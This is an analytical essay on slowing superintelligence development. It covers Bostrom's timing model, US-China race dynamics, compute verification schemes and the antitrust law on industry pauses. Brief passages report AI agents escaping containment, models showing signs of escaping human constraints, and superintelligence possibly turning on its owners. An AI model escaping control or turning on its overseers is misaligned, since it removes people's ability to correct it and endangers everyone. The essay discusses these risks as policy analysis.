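Bostrom's 2026 paper is about waiting. He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates, people could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if

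(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. In the general version, launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> are the yearly death rate and quality of life before a successful launch, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the same measures afterward. The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and did not improve their quality of life, the limit would be 33%.

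Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom then models safety research as reducing the risk over time. If the risk starts low, the best policy is usually to launch at once. If it starts higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and less than ten unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting gains little. But if the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. The best delay is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with their lives.

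The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after developers can study the dangerous system itself, stay fast for about another year, and then slow down. In many of his scenarios it is best to build that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that a rule that responds to tests is better than a fixed date, provided decision-makers are willing to let failed tests hold them back. Anthropic's abandoned promise suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

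Amodei wants to use the delay before models reach critical levels of capability, while Bostrom would save most of it until afterwards. Bostrom's timing requires developers to contain a superintelligent system while they study it, and to stop when their rivals have most to gain from carrying on. OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July. That favours taking at least some of the delay early, even if researchers learn less from each month of it.

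A simplification in Bostrom's model also makes delay look more harmful than it is. The model uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which for 8.2 billion people means 205 million deaths annually, more than three times the real number. When people have an average of 40 years left to live, most of their deaths lie decades ahead, so far fewer than a fortieth of them die in the next year. A short delay would therefore lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies, and the best delays should be somewhat longer than Bostrom reports.

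In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading fits the many scenarios in which Bostrom would speed up the early stages, but it leaves out the pause at the end. Bostrom is also more cautious about his conclusions than a reader would guess from his numbers. In a foreword to the LessWrong version, he advises readers not to fixate on the figures, and he told a commenter there that he would not, all things considered, endorse the paper's moral standpoint.

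That standpoint counts only people who are alive now, and it favours an earlier launch for the old, the sick and the poor than for the young and comfortable. Extinction is a much greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made it less likely. For that case, Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) recommends waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation during that year. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish developers would have reason to accept even more risk.

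### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Thirty million is about 0.37% of 8.2 billion, so the delay would save more lives than it loses if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%.

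| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed per year of delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents half, but each person saved gains 10 years and each person killed by AI loses 40 | 0.09 points |
| AI prevents half, and extinction also costs nine future lives for every person alive | 0.04 points |

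A shorter delay is justified by a smaller reduction in risk. Under the first row's assumption, the 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 14-day wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.04 points.

Whether a year's delay is justified depends more on the starting risk of extinction than on any row of the table. For someone who puts that risk at 10%, as MIRI's treaty proposal does for the sake of argument, the year's research has to remove just under 4% of it. At 1%, the research has to remove more than a third. Below 0.37%, even removing all the risk would not justify the delay, unless future generations count or AI would save fewer lives than the first row assumes.

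## Would rivals slow down too, and could anyone check?

Delaying an AI system by a year protects nobody if a rival builds the same system on the original date. The most common objection to a slowdown is that whoever slows down alone gives the lead to someone less careful. Oren Etzioni made this argument about China in 2017, and Anthropic made it about its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

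### The race as a game

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each expects to do better by racing. By cooperation they meant that developers can still compete but keep up an acceptable level of safety work, which usually takes time. They used letters for the payoffs, so the numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

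| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 9 |
| **A races** | A gets 9, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing.

If developers face these payoffs, the objection is correct, so the dispute is about whether they do. Askell and colleagues think cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, when they gain more by cooperating or lose more by all racing, and when a developer that holds back alone loses little to a rival that keeps racing. They expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together in the race, as the leading American AI companies are.

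The 9 is the most doubtful number, because it depends on the winner being able to use what it has won. A government that thought superintelligence might be impossible to control, as Andrea Miotti does, might value racing ahead alone at only 5. It would do best to slow down if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues also point out that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research.

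Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not generally compete by cutting safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make that expensive. A government could do the same to the AI companies on its own territory. Companies could also agree on penalties among themselves, if US competition law allows it, but industry schemes seem to work better with a regulator behind them. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a less successful chemical industry programme. A government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can back it with sanctions, while the chemical programme had no such support. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them has to make cheating unattractive in some other way.

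### How much checking is enough?

Suppose both sides have agreed to slow down. Compared with keeping the agreement, a cheat gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings on average

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, so that keeping the agreement pays, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

In the table, a cheat gets 9 instead of 6, so *G* is 3. If a cheat loses 9 when caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 3/12, or 25%, so inspectors could miss almost three out of four violations and still deter cheating.

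The result depends heavily on what happens to a cheat who is caught. If the other side merely starts racing again, the cheat's payoff drops from 6 to 2, so *L* is only 4 and the required chance of detection rises to 43%. For *L* to reach 9, other countries would have to add something like sanctions or a halt to chip supplies. *L* may also be close to zero if inspectors discover the violation only after the cheat has built a system that decides the race, and then only near-certain detection would deter anyone.

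Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so inspectors would get several chances to catch a violation. If each monthly check had a 10% chance of catching it, three checks would have a 27% chance. This assumes the checks are independent, but a well-hidden site could escape them all for the same reason.

### What China has, and what it has said

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that attribute about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or 5.5%. Chinese developers can use more than that, because they also rent computing power abroad. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington in his September essay to crack down on this remote access and on chip smuggling.

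Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation of American models. Anthropic has a stake in the claim, because it sells some of the models that others copy and lobbies for tighter controls. In September the FBI and two other US security agencies also accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

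If Chinese developers do depend on American models and chips, the objection to the United States slowing down alone is somewhat weaker. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too (interview summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Chinese companies can get close to American ones by copying them, but to overtake them they would need to make their own advances with far fewer chips. An American slowdown would therefore shrink the American lead well before it created a Chinese one. This is a good argument for a slowdown of some months, but a less convincing one for a slowdown of ten years, which would give China time to build up its own chip industry.

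Official Chinese responses to Amodei's essay were hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development* reports that Chinese AI experts also rejected a slowdown and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures.

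But in the same essay, Amodei had asked China to cooperate and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would obviously wonder what such cooperation was supposed to look like. The replies are therefore better evidence that China rejects a slowdown that would preserve an American lead than that it rejects all slowdowns.

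Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had been just as sceptical in June about Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), they wrote that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and that a pause based on agreement between companies ignores this. They also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Claude Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. If Americans asked a Chinese official for a pause, the official could reasonably ask whether the agency would pause too.

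Other Chinese statements show concern about the technology. In November 2026 the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Neither proposed that China slow down, but people who hold these views have a reason to listen to an offer.

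The two governments have at least agreed to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, two months before the Qiushi essay appeared, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither step commits anyone to a slower pace. Less than two weeks before the summit, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

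### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models would complicate an agreement even if both governments wanted one. The Fudan researchers argue that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups that work on AI. This is not a strong objection to a limit on the largest training runs, because almost none of those groups have enough chips for such a run. The limit would apply to the few companies that do, whether or not they publish their weights.

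Once a company has published a strong model, anyone with a copy can strip out its safeguards or train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, and no inspector could find all the copies. A country that was cheating could also start from the published model and skip most of the expensive pre-training.

An agreement would therefore need rules on both training models and publishing their weights. Limits on publishing would be awkward for Beijing, because Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. They would also make people more dependent on a few companies for access to models they could otherwise download.

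### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI. They divide the work into tracking new chips, watching data centres that countries have declared, and finding any they have hidden.

New chips are the easiest part to check because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that turns them into AI chips. Three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If a factory refused to let them in, the parties could insist that it stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today.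 They did not examine whether Taiwan or the companies would accept it.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the data centres that house only 15% of the total. Its researchers concentrated on very large sites and worked from public sources such as permits and satellite images. Governments could also demand sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

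### Watching what the chips do

Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors inside data centres. Cameras that reveal tampering would watch the equipment, and meters would measure its power use and network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem that American inspectors would not trust a Chinese monitoring chip, nor Chinese inspectors an American one. Its method records traffic where a cluster connects to the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to compare these records with what the owner says the cluster was doing.

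Inspectors must also distinguish training from ordinary use, or the agreement would have to shut down services that people rely on. A large training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling do too. No published study has measured how often a test based on power use raises a false alarm. Even at a rate of 1%, inspectors who tested 1,000 innocent data centres every month would wrongly accuse about ten a month, and governments would soon start to ignore the accusations.

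A simpler check is for inspectors to look at and test the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting them with cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training. This may not work for long, though, because researchers are learning to train models over slower connections. Training by trial and error is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of that time producing answers, as it does for customers.

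Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results, but this would catch a false declaration only afterwards. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that suitable monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, not including the time needed to negotiate its use. He has recommended grants to organisations building this equipment. Switching a data centre off and checking that it stays off already works, but it also stops everything else the data centre does.

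### Finding what a country has hidden

Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how well images can track the construction and operation of very large sites. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

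The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed two proposed training limits. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while separate plans by Miotti and Anthony Aguirre would ban those above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The calculation uses MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week.

| Hidden H100s | What shows from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
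|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 16 weeks | About 300 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 11 days | About 30 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal even with great effort | 3 hours | 16 weeks |

The higher limit is easier to check, but it allows much more powerful models. Satellites could help a great deal to enforce it, because breaking it within a year would take tens of thousands of chips in one place. They could do little to enforce the lower limit, which a cluster in a shipping container could break in four months. MIRI's treaty would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory and finding existing ones through sales records and informants.

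Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a country hiding a site could make it harder to find than the ordinary data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records are of limited use for finding AI data centres. A 10-megawatt site uses about as much power as some factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres larger than that. The cluster in the container would use 100 kilowatts, which would make it hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary business customers.

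People can reveal activity that equipment cannot detect, such as a training run disguised as customer service. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers, and evaluators embedded in companies might notice the same things. But a small site employs fewer people who might talk, and an engineer who exposed a secret military project in either country would risk prison. Six of the proposals would let inspectors visit a suspected site on demand, which would make a tip much more useful.

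Militaries are likely to resist such visits. Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored, and propose special arrangements to confirm that those sites are not training dangerous AI. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Inspectors can see less as more frontier AI moves onto such networks.

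Better algorithms are the hardest thing to detect, because a new training method may be known to only a few people and stored in a single file. They also weaken the other checks. MIRI estimates that the computing power needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 hidden chips to train today would take about 10,000 in just over two years and 1,000 about two years after that. The building housing them would then look ordinary in satellite images. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but a lower limit would be harder to enforce.

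### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Arms control shows that enemies can restrain themselves without trusting each other. The United States and Russia kept limits on their nuclear arsenals for decades under the START treaties, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023. The last treaty expired in 2026. Alexander says the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI agreement would probably need to last at least as long as the work it was meant to make time for, and this record suggests that governments can't count on that.

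An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. One reason, according to the Fudan researchers, is that missile silos are large and easy to see, while a company can train a model inside a private building. They also say that nuclear weapons changed slowly, whereas AI might go through several generations before negotiators finish. Such rapid change is more of a problem for rules about particular models than for a count of chips, which stays meaningful when the models change.

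Unlike warheads, chips are also used mostly for harmless work, so an inspector who finds one still has to learn what it has been used for. A warhead in the wrong place is already a violation. Small violations may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. One extra warhead changes little between countries that have thousands, but a hidden cluster could matter a great deal if it produced an AI system that could improve itself.

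In other respects, an agreement on AI may be easier than one on nuclear weapons. A country that wants to build a cluster of the most advanced chips depends on a handful of suppliers. Kokotajlo adds that, under present conditions, superintelligent AI would probably turn on the country that owns it, whereas a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to. A president might also be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator, which could not be done with nuclear weapons. A government that believed in both dangers would have selfish reasons to keep an agreement.

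Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly although the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. That comparison better describes the daily contact an agreement would require. But the United States and the Soviet Union already had a common enemy that was killing their soldiers, while in 2026 many American and Chinese officials still saw the other country as a greater danger than AI.

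### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed scenario for a joint American and Chinese slowdown. Subtitled "Plan A", it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

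The agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, and each sends inspectors to the other's factories.
2. They locate the existing chips from customer records and other evidence. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side can audit what the other is doing.
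4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies in both countries go on training and selling models below it.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment before going further.

Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began. This would directly address the compute overhang, but governments would have to destroy very valuable property just when they trusted each other least.

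Checking would be cheap by comparison. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion, and the addition to the price of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1% to 1%.

The plan allows for some cheating. If 1.5% of China's 1.12 million chips went undetected today, that would be about 17,000 chips, enough to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a week. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have about 65 times as many chips. But the transparency rule would give the secret project the open projects' best methods. The estimate that 98.5% of chips would be found is also optimistic compared with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million missing chips, about 5% of the world's total. Governments might close that gap by cooperating, since they could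 open records that outside researchers can't.

Plan A requires even more of politicians. An American president would have to let Chinese auditors into the country's most valuable data centres and give up much of its technological lead, and later presidents would have to keep the agreement. China would have to admit American auditors and declare all its chips, including smuggled ones. Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares some of the same fears and is behind, so enforced parity would suit it.

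That also makes the agreement hard to sell in Washington. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are those the United States is least likely to accept. An agreement that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Amodei's essay drew that response in September. Better inspection cannot settle this disagreement over terms, because it only checks whether the parties keep their word.

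The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it describes in detail how each side would watch the other but contains no procedures for making decisions. For example, someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling on capabilities and what happens if the two governments disagree. A commenter on the project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and relations with China as one problem by 2028. The commenter also thought a government that believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

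The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now believes the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. China would have to do less at the start, but an American president would have to accept a shrinking lead before knowing whether China would follow.

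## May competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development may be breaking the law, whereas governments that agree to slow it can pass laws their companies must follow. In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Six days later, four leading developers faced a lawsuit accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down.

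### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the core of American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

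A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves competitors made one, the court doesn't consider their reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Agreements to limit output are another, because customers pay more or go without when all the rivals supply less. A pause takes the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead warns that a court could treat it as illegal per se.

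In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. Unlike the carmakers, who delayed a safeguard, AI companies would be delaying the dangerous product itself. That is a large moral difference, but two Supreme Court cases suggest it may not be much of a legal defence.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), two universities challenged a plan by the body that runs American college sports to limit how many football games could be televised. Felstead quotes the Court's statement that limits on output are "ordinarily condemned" as illegal per se. The Court instead judged the football plan under the rule of reason, because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the plan down because the plan reduced the number of televised games and raised their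 price.

AI companies would struggle to use the same exception because each can build and sell a chatbot without its rivals' help. They could argue that no company can create a common safety standard alone. That is a fair argument for shared tests but a weaker one for an agreement to stop training.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle. The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court ruled against it, calling this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for safety.

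Companies that want a pause make a similar argument, that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not the companies' customers. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the companies would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger changes the rule, and they might fail.

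### Acting alone, sharing an auditor or signing a contract

A company that slows down alone takes little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. It can even copy a rival's public policy, as long as it decides to do so independently. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example of a company slowing down alone, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

A public offer to slow down if others do, like the one Anthropic made in June, is riskier. An offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has treated public offers as illegal invitations to collude. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks about prices on a call with investors. An unconditional promise to slow down is therefore legally safer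 than a conditional one, but it does less to address the fear that rivals will race ahead.

Under Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor design, each company signs its own contract with the auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies, but one company's failed test would still stop work at another. Separate contracts also don't rule out a conspiracy. In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five book publishers that had each signed a separate contract with it.

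Companies that sign a formal agreement with each other to pause take the greatest legal risk, because a court could condemn a written promise to supply less without considering the danger they hoped to avoid.

Congress could remove most of this risk by making the pause a legal duty. Felstead explains that if a statute required every developer to stop once its model passed a danger threshold, a developer that complied would not be conspiring with anyone. Amodei's November plan for legislation takes this approach. Companies that privately agreed to do more than the law required would still face the same risk.

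Encouragement from officials does not have the force of law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price, the Supreme Court held that the knowledge and acquiescence of government officials did not protect the companies. A president's request that AI companies slow down together would therefore not by itself make their agreement lawful.

### Why a good pause looks like a cartel

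Felstead points out that a pause needs a way to catch and punish developers who cheat, and that having one also helps to prove an illegal agreement. Cartels need the same thing because their members are just as tempted to cheat.

| What a pause needs | How a plaintiff could describe it |
|---|---|
| A firm commitment to stop | An agreement to limit output |
| Notice to rivals when a model fails a test | An exchange of sensitive information between competitors |
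| Inspectors who check that everyone has stopped | A system for policing the cartel |
| Penalties for carrying on | Punishment of members who compete |

So if companies make a pause vague enough to be much safer legally, they also make it easier to break. They could reduce the legal risk by agreeing on less, for example by sharing test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour while each company decides for itself how fast to build.

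A 1984 law reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. If competitors notify the government of a joint research project, courts judge it under the rule of reason and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The law generally does not protect agreements to restrict research that the companies conduct separately. Rivals can therefore pool their alignment research with some protection, but an agreement to limit each other's capability research would not have that protection.

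### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent all paying US subscribers and argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

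The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. Their complaint says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the proposal and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had by then spent several weeks working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The plaintiffs say the request for a waiver proves that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

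The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. The executives endorsed a slower pace but settled no terms, and publicly agreeing with an essay is not the same as promising to delay a model. Lehane's remark could hurt the companies more because it confirms that they were in contact, though much depends on whether they were discussing tests or speed.

The case is still a reason for caution. Successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year. Their loss would be $240 million, the companies would owe $720 million, and the subscribers could collect the full amount from any one company. Companies this rich could afford that, but business customers and state governments might also sue. Violating the Sherman Act is also a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors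 generally bring criminal charges only against blatant cartels.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors have had a right to lobby the government together, even for laws that would restrict competition.

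### Washington's answer

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption had not become law by 18 September, when the subscribers stated in their complaint that Congress had enacted none.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This exemption would be much broader than the waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei publicly requested. His waiver would let companies compare dangerous test results, but it would not necessarily let them agree to limit the pace of development. The Trump administration called the companies' bid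 "moat-digging", meaning that it suspected them of trying to keep competitors out.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, had already rejected a waiver. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability.

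Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Section 1 may forbid the companies from making that agreement with each other. He was right that each could slow down alone without a waiver, but his advice doesn't help a company that will slow down only if its rivals do.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could consistently want both a law and permission to act before Congress passes one. But Ferguson's view matters because the FTC would help write any official guidance.

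### Is the exemption a ruse?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". They propose structured AI safety talks instead, as a stopgap until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. On this view, the companies can discuss safety now without an exemption from Congress.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements to slow down, because companies can use them to save money on training, keep their positions and charge more for their existing models. An antitrust exemption would let them do this without accepting any duty to the public, and they could set the pace to suit their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

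The best reply is that the legal danger is real. Felstead, who does not think AI companies should have a general exemption, concludes that their lawyers may have good reason to advise against a pause. The subscribers' lawsuit supports his conclusion, since they filed it within a week of the essay and treated even the request for a waiver as evidence. Structured talks would help companies share what they know about dangers, but would not protect an agreement to act together on that knowledge.

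The critics are more convincing when they say that companies don't need an antitrust exemption to start slowing down. Anthropic invited in outside evaluators and delayed its next model without an exemption. Companies need one only for promises that depend on what their rivals do.

Congress could also make an exemption hard to abuse. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved plan, with officials overseeing their meetings. The Act exists mainly to increase supplies for national defence, so it fits a slowdown badly, but its safeguards are worth copying. An AI exemption could cover only pauses that follow a failed safety test, require companies to publish the terms, and expire after a year or two. A law requiring the pause would be better, because the companies would not choose the terms.

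### What guidance could do

In 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several respondents asked for protection for AI companies that work together on safety. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

Many competition lawyers prefer guidance to an exemption. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department can answer quickly,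 as it did in 2020 when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate during the pandemic.

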